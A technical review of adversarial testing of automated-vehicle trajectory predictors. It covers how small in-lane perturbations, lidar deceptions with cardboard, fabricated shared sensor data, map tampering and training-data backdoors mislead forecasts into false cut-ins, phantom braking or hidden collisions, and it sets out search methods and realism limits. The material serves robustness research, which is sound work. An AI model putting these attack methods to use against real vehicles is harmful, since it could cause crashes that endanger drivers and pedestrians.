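# Testing automated vehicles against adversarial perturbations that stay in lane and evade detection

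## How an automated vehicle predicts other cars, and how a small change misleads it

To plan its path, an automated vehicle forecasts where nearby cars will be over the next few seconds, a task called trajectory prediction. Since 2022, researchers have tested trajectory prediction by searching for small changes in another car's motion that make the forecast badly wrong.

In a typical case, an automated vehicle and another car are side by side on a city street. The other car drives straight on in its own lane but weaves slightly, staying within half a metre of the path it would otherwise have taken. The automated vehicle wrongly predicts that the car is about to cut in, and brakes hard. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) built this case in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* by altering the path of one car in recorded traffic. The altered car is called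 the perturbed vehicle. The half metre is the displacement bound, the largest distance that any point of the altered path may lie from the original.

The other car is thirty or forty centimetres to one side, and the automated vehicle's sensors measure that correctly. The software then makes a wrong inference from those measurements.

### From sensors to steering

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form of the chain of separate modules that most research assumes. A detector takes the points returned by a laser scanner (lidar) and fits a box around each object, with a position, size, heading and confidence score. A tracker links each car's boxes over time into a history, and a predictor extends that history into the future. The planner picks a path and speed for the automated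 vehicle, ruling out those that would run into a predicted path, and a controller carries out the plan by steering and braking. The cycle repeats several times a second.

Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, that errors pass down such a chain. A bad detection leads to a bad track and then a bad prediction, and a "ghost" track gives the planner a forecast for a car that does not exist. They also describe alternatives that train detection and prediction together in one network. This removes some of the hand-overs between stages, but errors in the shared features can still spread.

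Deployed systems no longer match the textbook chain exactly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model in which one component, the World Decoder, both predicts other road users and generates the vehicle's own path. A separate onboard layer then checks that path. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, lists "agent predictions" and "driving actions" as distinct outputs, so a tester with inside access could still measure prediction error. How a given error would affect the driving is harder to infer from published experiments, because nearly all of them use open research models. A check on the vehicle's own path also might not catch the falsely predicted cut-in, since braking in lane is a drivable maneuver.

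### What a predictor receives and returns

The predictor's main input is a short list of recent positions for every car in view. According to Zhang and colleagues, most predictors use two to three seconds of history, sampled two to ten times a second. Apollo 6.0, an open-source driving system from Baidu, uses two seconds at ten samples a second, or about twenty positions per car. For nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving, Zhang and colleagues had the model forecast the next six seconds from only four past positions, half a second apart.

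Besides positions, many models take inputs such as speed, heading and the histories of neighbouring cars. Some work directly from sensor data. Others use a detailed map with lane edges, crossings and stop signs, usually cropped to the 50 to 100 metres around the vehicle.

A prediction model may output a single future path or several, each with a probability. Several paths better represent the uncertainty at a junction where a lane allows both going straight and turning left. Some models instead output a manoeuvre label ("changes lane", "keeps lane") or a grid showing which patches of road other vehicles will probably occupy.

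An error of 0.3 m in a car's observed position can lead a predictor to forecast a lane change, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a crude predictor draws a line through the last two positions and extends it. The positions are half a second apart, and the last one is 0.3 m too far left, so the car appears to be moving left at 0.6 m/s. Over the next three seconds, the forecast moves it another 1.8 m, which puts it 2.1 m from its original line. That is more than half a lane, which is about 1.85 m in the datasets of the 2022 study. Real predictors are neural networks, and most are less crude than this, though some only slightly. One of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested, FQA, relied mainly on the last two positions.

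Ignoring small drifts would not solve the problem, because a genuine lane change also starts as a drift of a few decimetres. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give a slight lean to the left, along with the indicator, as an example of how a driver's intention first becomes visible. A predictor that waited for a larger movement would give its warning late. Useful prediction therefore requires some of this sensitivity, and it is difficult to tell how much of it is excessive.

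### Measuring a wrong prediction

Two measures dominate the literature. Write $\hat{y}_t$ for the predicted position at step $t$, $y_t$ for the true one, and $T$ for the number of steps forecast. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t-y_t\rVert ,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat{y}_T-y_T\rVert .$$

If the car in the example above actually continues along its original line, the prediction errors at the six half-second steps are 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1 m, which gives an ADE of 1.35 m and an FDE of 2.1 m.

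For models that return several futures, benchmarks often report only the error of the one closest to the car's actual path (minADE). This understates the effect of an attack. If the car keeps its lane and one of five forecasts shows that, minADE will be low even when the most probable forecast shows a cut-in and the planner brakes for it. The 2022 study scored the most probable path instead.

ADE and FDE measure the size of a prediction error but not its direction, which matters because a car wrongly predicted to drift away from the automated vehicle is no threat to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore added four measures that count only the part of the error pointing left, right, forwards or backwards, by projecting each error onto a unit vector in that direction. Lou and colleagues argue for measuring the distance between the other car's predicted path and the automated vehicle's planned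 path instead. This seems right for a safety test, although it makes the result depend on the planner as well as the predictor.

### Adversarial perturbations and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen by search to do the most harm. For a recorded history $X$, a predictor $f$ and the true future $Y$, the tester looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

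$$\max_{\delta\in C}\; L\bigl(f(X+\delta),\,Y\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the chosen measure of error and $C$ is the set of changes that the rules allow. Random sensor noise of the same size is a far milder test, because most random wobbles push the forecast nowhere in particular.

The result depends on $C$, so Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, say that a claim of robustness must come with a precise definition of the attack it covers. They distinguish adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change, from natural robustness, which concerns changes that respect vehicle physics and look like normal driving. An in-lane perturbation involves both kinds, because the search is for the worst case among paths that look ordinary.

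Searches also differ in how much of the model they use. A white-box search uses the model's internal gradients, which show how the output would shift if each input position moved slightly. A black-box search uses only the model's outputs. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) describes white-box searches as generally effective and black-box searches as sometimes slow and unreliable. It also notes an intermediate option, which is to run the search on a substitute model and transfer the result.

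An attack can succeed with very little output from the prediction model. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used only a yes-or-no answer to whether the forecast had gone wrong in the intended way, yet it produced the intended false manoeuvre in 41 to 81% of trials, with perturbations below 0.45 m. Withholding a model's internals is therefore weak protection. A developer testing its own vehicle already has the model's gradients and has no good reason not to use them.

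### Inventing a manoeuvre and hiding one

A forecast can falsely predict braking, just as it can falsely predict a cut-in. In another case from the 2022 study, the perturbed vehicle drives about 10 m ahead of the automated vehicle, keeping to its route while its speed fluctuates slightly. The forecasts fall short by 2.99 m on average, compared with 0.22 m before the perturbation, and the planner slows the automated vehicle for a predicted stop that does not happen.

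An altered path can also hide a real manoeuvre, making the automated vehicle predict that a car moving into its lane will continue straight. With a displacement bound of 1 m, the automated vehicle recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds later than it otherwise would have. The average sideways error only doubled, from 0.61 to 1.22 m, which is much less than in the invented braking. But the hidden lane change is arguably more dangerous, so ranking test cases by prediction error alone could put the two in the wrong order.

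Schumann and colleagues extend the hidden case to a collision, in what they call a false negative collision attack. The perturbed vehicle's real path hits the automated vehicle, while the forecast shows it passing clear. They add a condition that earlier work had neglected, which is that the perturbed vehicle must still be physically able to make the hidden maneuver. If a driver intends to turn left but alters the approach so much that the turn becomes impossible, a forecast of no turn is correct and the attack has not deceived the automated vehicle.

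### Three ways in

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by when in a system's life they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For trajectory prediction, capability mostly means what the attacker can alter.

The simplest method is for the attacker to drive the altered path. The predictor then receives an accurate history, so better sensors would not help. Lou and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because a driver can hardly follow a computed path to the decimetre and the path assumes a speed for the automated vehicle that may turn out to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had examined a related problem, that the attacker cannot know in advance how the surrounding traffic will move. When they replaced the recorded motion of other road users with forecasts, the attack kept 95% of its effect on prediction error. But that result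 comes from recorded data and does not show whether a driver could steer precisely enough.

Another way to mislead the predictor is to corrupt what the automated vehicle senses, so that the other car only appears to move. In experiments by Lou and colleagues, pieces of cardboard around a parked car distorted the bounding boxes computed from lidar data enough for the predictor to forecast that the car would pull out. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies vehicles that share sensor data, where one dishonest participant can shift the reported position of a third car by about half a metre. An independent view of the same car can help against corrupted sensing, but not when the car has really moved.

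The remaining route is to alter the predictor's information about the car's surroundings rather than the car's past trajectory. Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks*, changed the map supplied to the predictor. Attackers can also tamper with the training data. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) presents a method for planting examples that contain a trigger, so that the model is already faulty before it reaches the road.

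### How the question arose

The idea came from image recognition. In an early road example cited by Hagenus and colleagues, black and white stickers made a classifier misread traffic signs. Researchers then attacked other parts of the driving software, including object detection, object tracking and lane finding. Attacks on prediction came later, and Zhang and colleagues presented their 2022 paper as the first to take real-world constraints into account. Later that year, *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) built a model of vehicle dynamics into its search for altered paths to keep them realistic.

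The predictors in those first studies are now old, but the weakness persists. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) applied drivable perturbations to two predictors on traffic recorded at German roundabouts. With displacement limited to 0.25 m, the ADE of Trajectron++, which the 2022 study had also tested, rose from 0.12 m to 4.99 m, while that of ADAPT rose from 0.54 m to 0.66 m. The effect varies too much between models for a single number to describe the vulnerability of trajectory prediction in general.

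A big enough swerve would mislead any predictor and most human drivers. An in-lane perturbation is a more telling test because it has to meet three conditions: the perturbed vehicle stays in its lane, a real car could drive the altered path, and neither people nor automatic checks notice anything wrong. Meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the others. A path that jumps between 0.2 m left and 0.2 m right of its line every tenth of a second stays well inside the lane, but it would require sideways accelerations of about 80 m/s², about eight times gravity. The altered paths from 2022 respected limits on both position and acceleration, but their acceleration changed unusually often, a pattern Zhang and colleagues found to be rare in normal traffic.

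## Setting the limits: lane position, vehicle dynamics and intended manoeuvre

A search for the most misleading path tends to produce any motion that its limits don't rule out. The tester therefore has to set numerical limits for "stays in lane", "a real car could drive it" and "still makes the same manoeuvre" before the search starts. Researchers have tightened these limits since 2022, and in doing so have found that a real car could not drive at least a tenth of the early altered paths, and possibly most of them.

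### From lane width to a displacement bound

A car of width $w$ in the centre of a lane of width $W$ has half the difference free on each side. Zhang and colleagues used typical figures from their urban data, a 3.7 m lane and a 1.7 m car:

$$d_{\max}=\frac{W-w}{2}=\frac{3.7-1.7}{2}=1.0\ \text{m}.$$

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) assumed a 3.5 m lane and the same car, which gives 0.9 m. In both cases the result became the displacement bound.

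The calculation assumes that the car starts in the centre of its lane, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If the recorded driver was 0.4 m left of centre, only 0.6 m remains on that side, and a perturbation of 1 m to the left puts the wheels 0.4 m over the line. Vehicle width matters as much. A truck 2.5 m wide has 0.6 m to spare on each side in the wider lane and 0.5 m in the narrower one, so a bound derived from a car lets the truck move 0.4 m into the next lane.

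The bound is also weak because it measures distance from the original path, which need not follow a lane. In the hidden lane change from the 2022 study, the recorded car was crossing into the automated vehicle's lane even before its path was altered. Schumann and colleagues applied their 0.9 m bound to left turns across a junction. In such cases the bound still usefully keeps the altered path close to the original, but it does not ensure that the car stays in lane.

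Later experiments often use smaller bounds as well. *STEP* (2025), a benchmark for trajectory predictors, uses 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m, as do Schumann and colleagues (2026) in their work on smoothing. Most of these objections no longer apply at 0.25 m, because even the truck stays in lane if it starts within 25 cm of the centre.

### Position along and across the lane

The lane condition is easier to state in coordinates that follow the road. Let $s$ be the distance along the lane's centre line and $n$ the sideways distance of the car's centre from that line. A car of length $\ell$ that points at an angle $\psi$ to the lane stays inside it if

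$$|n|+\frac{w}{2}\cos\psi+\frac{\ell}{2}\,|\sin\psi|\;\le\;\frac{W}{2}.$$

For a car that points straight ahead, this reduces to the earlier calculation. For a weaving car, the angle slightly reduces the permitted offset. A 4.5 m long car that travels at 10 m/s and drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s points about 3° off the lane direction, so its corners reach about 11 cm further out and the permitted offset falls from 1.0 m to about 0.89 m.

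In the same coordinates, an ordinary displacement bound is also too tight along the lane. It treats a metre forwards like a metre sideways, though only the sideways one threatens the lane position. Suppose a driver brakes steadily for three seconds. To end up no more than 1 m behind the car's position in the original trajectory, the driver may brake at only $2\times1/3^2\approx0.22$ m/s², which a passenger would hardly feel. A 1 m bound, though generous across the lane, therefore rules out many ordinary speed differences that would be fair test cases.

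Testing against the lane edge requires a map, and only one of the three datasets in the 2022 study, nuScenes, included one. That may be why a bound on distance from the old path became standard. A tester with lane geometry can instead apply the condition above directly, with a separate limit on displacement along the lane.

### Limits taken from traffic statistics

A path that stays in lane may still be impossible for a vehicle to follow. Zhang and colleagues took their limits on motion from the data. Across all trajectories in each test set, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of speed, of acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and of the rate at which each acceleration changes (jerk). An altered path had to keep every one of these values within $\mu\pm3\sigma$. For normally distributed values, this range would cover about 99.7% of the data and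 exclude the outliers.

When a proposed perturbation $\Delta$ broke a limit, their method multiplied all of it by the largest $\theta$ between 0 and 1 for which $\theta\Delta$ met every limit. Suppose a car is accelerating at 1 m/s², the limit is 2.55 m/s², and the perturbation would add 4 m/s² at a single sample. Then $1+4\theta\le2.55$ gives $\theta\approx0.39$, and the displacement at every other sample also shrinks to 39% of its proposed value, even where it broke no limit. The rule is simple and safe, but it leaves much of the permitted range unused.

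The limits themselves differ greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Acceleration along path (m/s²) | Acceleration across path (m/s²) | Jerk along path (m/s³) | Jerk across path (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape (urban) | 9.91 | 1.91 | 16.84 | 3.15 |
| nuScenes (urban) | 2.55 | 0.94 | 3.91 | 1.07 |
| NGSIM (highway) | 1.46 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 0.93 |

The fourfold difference between the datasets probably comes from noise in the recorded positions, which inflates $\sigma$ and therefore the limits. Urban cars are very unlikely to be four times as powerful in one dataset as in the other.

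Cao and colleagues, who developed AdvDO, object to setting limits from dataset statistics because the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car manages about 10 m/s². The objection is only partly fair, since the three-standard-deviation rule had already cut the nuScenes limit to 2.55 m/s². It applies much better to the Apolloscape limit of 9.91 m/s².

Their other objection, that the earlier study limited the wrong quantities, seems stronger. Sideways acceleration equals $v^2\kappa$, where $v$ is speed and $\kappa$ is curvature, the inverse of the turning radius. At 1 m/s, a limit of 0.94 m/s² permits a radius of about 1 m, whereas an ordinary car needs around 5 m. The limit would therefore allow a slow car to turn almost on the spot. Cao and colleagues show one altered path from the earlier search that turns nearly 90 degrees within a short distance.

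### What two samples a second conceal

Any check on acceleration also depends on how often the dataset records a position. Take a path that lies a distance $A$ to the left of its original line at one sample, $A$ to the right at the next, and so on. The usual estimate of sideways acceleration uses three successive positions:

$$a_t\approx\frac{n_{t+1}-2n_t+n_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2},\qquad\text{so here}\quad |a_t|=\frac{4A}{\Delta t^2}.$$

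With $A=0.2$ m and ten samples a second, this is $0.8/0.01=80$ m/s², the impossible value mentioned earlier. At four samples a second it is 12.8 m/s². At two samples a second, the rate of both nuScenes and Apolloscape, it is 3.2 m/s², which a car can reach in a sharp swerve. A check at that rate would therefore not rule out the same displacements.

Even 3.2 m/s² underestimates the sideways acceleration of a car that drives through those points. If the car follows a sine curve with one full swing per second, its sideways acceleration peaks at $0.2\times(2\pi)^2\approx7.9$ m/s², near the grip limit of ordinary tyres. The estimate from half-second samples is less than half of this because it averages over the narrow peaks.

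By the same arithmetic, the Apolloscape limits allow a car to alternate between 0.26 m ahead of its original position and 0.26 m behind it, switching every half second. The estimated jerk is $8A/\Delta t^3\approx16.6$ m/s³ and the estimated acceleration is 4.2 m/s², both within the lengthwise limits. But to drive this path smoothly, the car would have to accelerate and brake at about 10 m/s² once every second.

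Faster sampling does not fully solve the problem, because it also amplifies measurement noise. Random position errors of 5 cm produce errors of about 12 m/s² in the estimated acceleration at ten samples a second, compared with 0.5 m/s² at two. A strict check on raw positions would then reject genuine trajectories. Schumann and colleagues had to smooth the trajectories in their driving-simulator dataset, L-GAP, before using them.

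Cao and colleagues handle sparse data by reconstructing the motion between samples. They first connect the recorded points with straight lines and calculate the acceleration and curvature a car would need at many closely spaced times. An optimiser then adjusts the acceleration and curvature to bring the path as close as possible to the recorded positions while keeping the motion within a realistic range. This can show that some drivable path fits the samples, which is enough for the tester, but it cannot recover what the driver did between them.

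### Altering the controls instead of the positions

Once they have the controls, Cao and colleagues alter those and leave the positions to follow. They use a kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front and one rear wheel and assumes that the wheels roll without sliding. The car can then move only where it points, and sideways jumps become impossible. Schumann and colleagues adopt the same approach. With heading $\theta$, acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$, their model first updates the speed and the heading, where a prime marks the value one time step later:

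$$v'=v+a\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta'=\theta+v\,\kappa\,\Delta t .$$

The car then moves a distance $v'\,\Delta t$ in its new direction:

$$x'=x+v'\,\Delta t\,\cos\theta',\qquad y'=y+v'\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta' .$$

Inverting the first pair of equations gives the controls that produce a recorded path: $a=(v'-v)/\Delta t$ and $\kappa=(\theta'-\theta)/(v\,\Delta t)$. Many datasets contain only positions, so Schumann and colleagues start the calculation by assuming constant speed and heading over the first two steps. They treat an apparent turn of more than 90 degrees between steps as a change between forward and reverse, because otherwise a reversing car would appear to spin around.

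At every time step $t$ the tester then adds a perturbation $\delta_{a,t}$ to the acceleration and $\delta_{\kappa,t}$ to the curvature. Schumann and colleagues restrict both with two kinds of limit:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max(-2,\;a_{\min}-a_t)\;&\le\;\delta_{a,t}\;\le\;\min(2,\;a_{\max}-a_t)\\
\max(-0.05,\;-0.2-\kappa_t)\;&\le\;\delta_{\kappa,t}\;\le\;\min(0.05,\;0.2-\kappa_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The relative limits, which come from AdvDO, restrict how far the altered driving may depart from the recorded driving to 2 m/s² in acceleration and 0.05 per metre in curvature. The absolute limits apply to the altered driving itself. Its curvature may not exceed 0.2 per metre, a turning radius of 5 m, and its acceleration must stay between the lowest and highest values in the dataset. The absolute acceleration limits are loose for L-GAP because it includes several collisions with very high decelerations.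 Schumann and colleagues suggest replacing the extremes with a quantile. Without that change, the relative limits provide most of the constraint.

These limits suit a slow turn better than fast driving. At 10 m/s, a curvature change of 0.05 per metre adds $10^2\times0.05=5$ m/s² of sideways acceleration. At 20 m/s it adds 20 m/s², which is far beyond the grip of any ordinary tyre, but the bicycle model does not show this because it assumes that tyres never slide. A test that covers both slow and fast driving needs to limit both curvature and sideways acceleration, because a curvature limit alone fails at high speed and an acceleration limit alone fails at low speed.

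Limits on the controls also do not keep the car in its lane. Suppose a car drives straight at 10 m/s and the search changes the curvature by 0.01 per metre for one tenth of a second. The heading changes by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, and nothing afterwards corrects it. The car then drifts sideways by 10 cm every second, or half a metre in five seconds. A small change in control grows into a large change in position, so the method needs a separate limit on position.

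AdvDO limits the attack by adding three penalty terms to its objective, for collisions with other road users, distance from the original path and unrealistic motion. Each term needs a chosen weight or range, so the results depend partly on a kind of tuning that a plain displacement bound avoids.

### Smoother steering and a clean return

The bicycle model still lets curvature jump from one extreme to the other between two time steps, which a driver cannot do because the steering wheel takes time to turn. *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes these jumps by building the altered path from short arcs whose curvature changes gradually.

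Yin and colleagues' method has two stages. The first uses an ordinary gradient search to look for a set of positions, each within 1 m of the recorded one, that misleads the predictor as much as possible. The search ignores vehicle dynamics, so the result may be undrivable and serves only as a reference. They then attach to this reference the car's real state before the altered stretch and its first real position afterwards. In the second stage, a simulated car follows the reference by pure pursuit, a standard steering method that aims at a point ahead on the path. The car advances in arcs of 0.2 m, with a limit on how fast the curvature may change. The method then samples the driven path at the dataset's interval.

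The simulated car looks further ahead when it drives faster. The look-ahead distance $p$ is twice the average speed, so it is 20 m at 10 m/s, and the desired curvature is

$$\kappa=\frac{2\vartheta}{p^2},$$

where $\vartheta$ is the sideways distance of the target point from the car's current heading. Substituting $p=2v$ gives a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa=\vartheta/2$. A target 1 m to the side calls for 0.5 m/s² at any speed. This is the advantage over fixed statistical limits, which Yin and colleagues criticise as unsuitable for both very slow and very fast traffic.

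They also criticise AdvDO because its altered path gradually drifts away from the original, leaving an unnatural join where the recorded future begins. Their own path steers back towards the first recorded future position once that position is within the look-ahead distance. But the 1 m limit applies to the reference, not the path the simulated car drives. Pure pursuit usually cuts corners, which reduces the displacement, but a careful tester would measure the finished path again.

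### Keeping the original manoeuvre possible

A clean join matters because testers compare the prediction with what the car did next in the recording. The comparison is meaningless if the car could no longer have made that manoeuvre, as with the left turn that an altered approach makes impossible.

A path can meet every limit on its past and still fail this test. Suppose a car is 0.8 m left of its original line at the moment of prediction and drifting left at 1 m/s, and the bound is 0.9 m. All its observed positions are acceptable, but to stop the drift within the remaining 0.1 m it would need a sideways acceleration of $1^2/(2\times0.1)=5$ m/s². At 10 m/s this means a curvature of 0.05 per metre, so the car would have to immediately make the largest change in curvature that the control limits allow.

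Schumann and colleagues therefore let the search alter both past and future controls, although the predictor receives only the past. The altered future shows that the car can continue from its new position and speed, within the same control limits, and stay close to its original path. If the search cannot find such a continuation, it must discard that altered past.

They enforce closeness with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises without limit as a point approaches the bound:

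$$\ell_t=-\ln\bigl(d_{\max}-d_t\bigr).$$

With $d_{\max}=0.9$ m, the penalty is 0.1 for a point on the original path, 0.8 for a point 0.45 m away, 2.3 at 0.8 m and 4.6 at 0.89 m. The search minimises the attack goal plus the average of this penalty over the path. A large step could overshoot the barrier, so if a step puts the path outside the bound, the method halves the step size and retries until the path is back inside.

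There are two ways to measure the distance $d_t$. The time-specific distance compares each altered position with the recorded position at the same moment, so it also counts being ahead or behind. The trajectory-specific distance is the shortest distance to any part of the recorded path, so it ignores timing and restricts mainly sideways movement. Schumann and colleagues use the looser trajectory-specific distance for the future, where the car only has to make the same manoeuvre. For the past, they try the time-specific distance alone and a combination that applies the trajectory-specific distance throughout and the time-specific distance at the last observed moment. They add the time-specific distance there because a car free to run early or late might reach the junction when its turn would cause a crash.

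Adding the future limits kept the altered paths closer to the original driving. When the search aimed to raise ADE under the time-specific limit, the largest displacement in the observed path averaged 0.84 m without future limits and 0.15 m with them. Average acceleration fell from 1.66 to 0.90 m/s², compared with 0.51 m/s² in the original driving. The future limits also removed much of the effect on the prediction.

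The limits may not fully explain this. Under the same limits, a search aimed at FDE used displacements of up to 0.46 m on average and raised ADE more than the search aimed at ADE did. The ADE search had therefore stopped well short of the worst path the limits allowed. In a test with a nominal bound of 0.9 m, the car can move just 15 cm, so anyone who reports such a result should give both the actual and the allowed displacement.

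The guarantee also extends only as far into the future as the experiment does, which here was 1.2 seconds. That is enough for a car already starting its turn but much shorter than a typical lane change. *STEP* applied the same kind of limits to roundabout traffic with a six-second forecast, which is more demanding.

Earlier work has partly applied this idea. When Zhang and colleagues checked acceleration, they included three recorded points (1.5 seconds at two samples per second) on either side of the altered stretch, so an abrupt return to the recorded future would have broken their limits. Cao and colleagues tried a version of AdvDO that fixed the car's final observed state, so the recorded future remained as drivable as before. This version added less than half as much ADE as the one that fixed only the starting state, which suggests that much of the measured vulnerability depends on the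 car's final observed position and motion.

### How realistic the altered paths turned out to be

Three groups have re-run the 2022 search and compared its paths with their own.

| Test | Samples per second | What it measured | Earlier search | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 2 | Share of paths that break vehicle limits | 9–19% | 0% |
| Yin and colleagues | 2 | Maximum acceleration | About 10% of paths above 6 m/s² | All within 1.8 m/s² |
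| Schumann and colleagues | 10 | Average acceleration | 36–49 m/s² | 0.8–1.8 m/s² |

Cao and colleagues found that most of the earlier paths were feasible. Yin and colleagues, who take 6 m/s² as the usual maximum acceleration for an ordinary car, found the same. Schumann and colleagues, however, found average accelerations of four to five times gravity, about the same as when they altered positions with no dynamic limits. Their result differs so much from the first two that it seems at first to come from a different method.

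The sampling interval probably explains much of the gap. The altered positions in the third test were on average only 12 to 18 cm from the originals, but successive positions were a tenth of a second apart, and the alternating example shows that shifts of that size can produce enormous accelerations over such a short interval. The collisions in L-GAP also contributed, because they widened the statistical limits so much that the limits excluded almost nothing. Schumann and colleagues blame the lack of relative limits and accept that their choice of dataset restricts the conclusion. Their result is good evidence that statistical limits can fail completely, but it does not show that every path in the 2022 study was impossible.

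AdvDO's score of zero is to be expected, because the method enforces the limits that the test checks. A version of the earlier search with realistic bounds and a curvature limit also scored zero, but it hardly affected the predictions any more. A separate, more informative comparison measured how much altering the car's behaviour changed its influence on surrounding traffic. The change was 2.33 for the earlier search and 1.12 to 1.34 for the two versions of AdvDO, where lower means closer to the original behaviour. In one case the earlier search made a car that had been driving straight swerve left, and a predictor should not be faulted for responding to that change.

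Enforcing realistic limits can bias the results, because the method has to smooth the trajectory and smoother input may be easier to predict. In the *STEP* experiments, paths designed to mislead other models sometimes made the predictor ADAPT slightly more accurate, and smoothing is the suggested reason. A fair baseline would therefore be the original path, passed through the same reconstruction without any perturbation.

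Researchers have not agreed on one set of limits. In 2026 Schumann and colleagues described their approach as the only available one that is realistic and preserves the vehicle's original behaviour, though Yin and colleagues might disagree. In the same month, Li and colleagues instead dropped explicit physical limits from DTP-Attack. They argue that hand-set constraints describe real vehicles poorly and trap the search in weak solutions, and that a path close enough to the original will be drivable anyway. The measurements at ten samples a second are strong evidence against that last claim, because the impossible paths were, on average, less than 20 cm from real ones.

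## Finding the worst in-lane path and measuring the prediction error

Once the limits are set, the tester has to find the path within them that produces the worst prediction. Trying every path is not feasible because six past positions have twelve coordinates, and even ten trial values for each would give a trillion combinations. Researchers use search algorithms instead, and the errors they report depend heavily on the algorithm and on what it maximises.

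### Why a small offset grows

Predictors turn small differences between recent positions into large differences later on. The crude predictor described earlier, which extends the line through the last two positions, shows how. If $n_0$ is the car's current sideways position and $n_{-1}$ its position one sample ago, the forecast $h$ seconds ahead is

$$\hat n(h)=n_0+\frac{h}{\Delta t}\,(n_0-n_{-1}).$$

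At two samples a second and three seconds ahead, the forecast equals $7n_0-6n_{-1}$. Moving the last position 0.2 m left therefore shifts the forecast 1.4 m left, while moving both positions 0.2 m left shifts it only 0.2 m. Moving the last position 0.2 m left and the one before it 0.2 m right shifts the forecast 2.6 m, the largest shift possible within a 0.2 m bound.

For this predictor, the signs of the two coefficients give the worst perturbation, so no search is needed. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but for small changes its gradient shows which way to move each position and how much the forecast would respond.

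At ten samples a second, the coefficients become 31 and −30, and the same 0.2 m shift of the last position moves the forecast by 6.2 m. No car can move 0.2 m sideways in a tenth of a second, so at this sampling rate the result depends mostly on the dynamic limits.

Using more of the position history should make the forecast less sensitive to small changes. A forecast from a best-fit line through four positions, half a second apart, weights them by 2.5, 1, −0.5 and −2, from latest to earliest. Moving the latest position by 0.2 m shifts the forecast by 0.5 m, and the worst combination of 0.2 m moves across all four positions shifts it by 1.2 m, less than half as much as before.

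Real models do not follow this rule. Zhang and colleagues tested FQA, which relies mainly on the last two positions, and Trajectron++ on the urban Apolloscape data. Trajectron++ was more accurate without an attack, but under attack its average displacement error (ADE) was 7.11 m, compared with 5.64 m for FQA. Their explanation is that changes to older positions hardly affect FQA, whereas Trajectron++ also calculates motion features from the positions, so a change to any of them can distort its predictions.

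### Choosing what to maximise

The search maximises a measure of error $L$ over the set $C$ of permitted changes. The simplest choices for $L$ are ADE and the final displacement error (FDE). To produce a particular false manoeuvre, Zhang and colleagues maximise one of their four directional measures, the average deviation to the left, to the right, forwards or backwards:

$$D=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-y_t)^{\top} r_t ,$$

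where $r_t$ is the unit vector in the chosen direction. They take the forward direction from the car's true movement between successive positions.

In the 0.2 m example, the forecast errors at the six half-second steps are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 m. The deviation to the left is the mean of these errors, which is 0.9 m. The deviation to the right is −0.9 m, and the forward deviation is zero. ADE is also 0.9 m, but it would be the same if the forecast veered right by the same amount.

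Zhang and colleagues treat an average deviation of more than 1.85 m, half a lane width, as likely to affect the driving. This threshold is strict for a forecast that drifts steadily sideways, because with the proportions of the example, an average of only 1.2 m puts the final predicted position half a lane away.

A large prediction error does not necessarily create the danger the tester intended. Schumann and colleagues tested Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that 16 people drove in a simulator, across the path of an oncoming automated vehicle. When the search could move positions freely to raise ADE, ADE reached about 4 m, but the share of forecasts that showed a collision fell from 1.5% to 0.7%. This is probably because many of the false forecasts showed a turn wide enough to miss the oncoming vehicle, an explanation they give for a related result. Even a search aimed directly at false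 collisions raised the share to only about 2%.

The search for a hidden collision put 72% of the altered paths on a collision course, but ADE stayed at 0.12 m, the same as without an attack. ADE compares the forecast with the recorded future, so it does not account for the collision course that the car now takes. This result is weaker evidence against the predictor than it seems, because the largest change to each observed path averaged only 7 cm. The collision therefore comes mainly from what the car does after the moment of prediction, which hardly any predictor could foresee.

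A more precise objective is to specify the false forecast itself. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, choose a target path $z_t$ and minimise the weighted distance between it and the forecast:

$$\min_{\delta\in C}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\lVert \hat y_t-z_t\rVert ,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t=1 .$$

The weights increase with time, so the search depends most on where the forecast ends. This suits a false cut-in, where whether the car appears to end up in front of the automated vehicle matters more than how it gets there.

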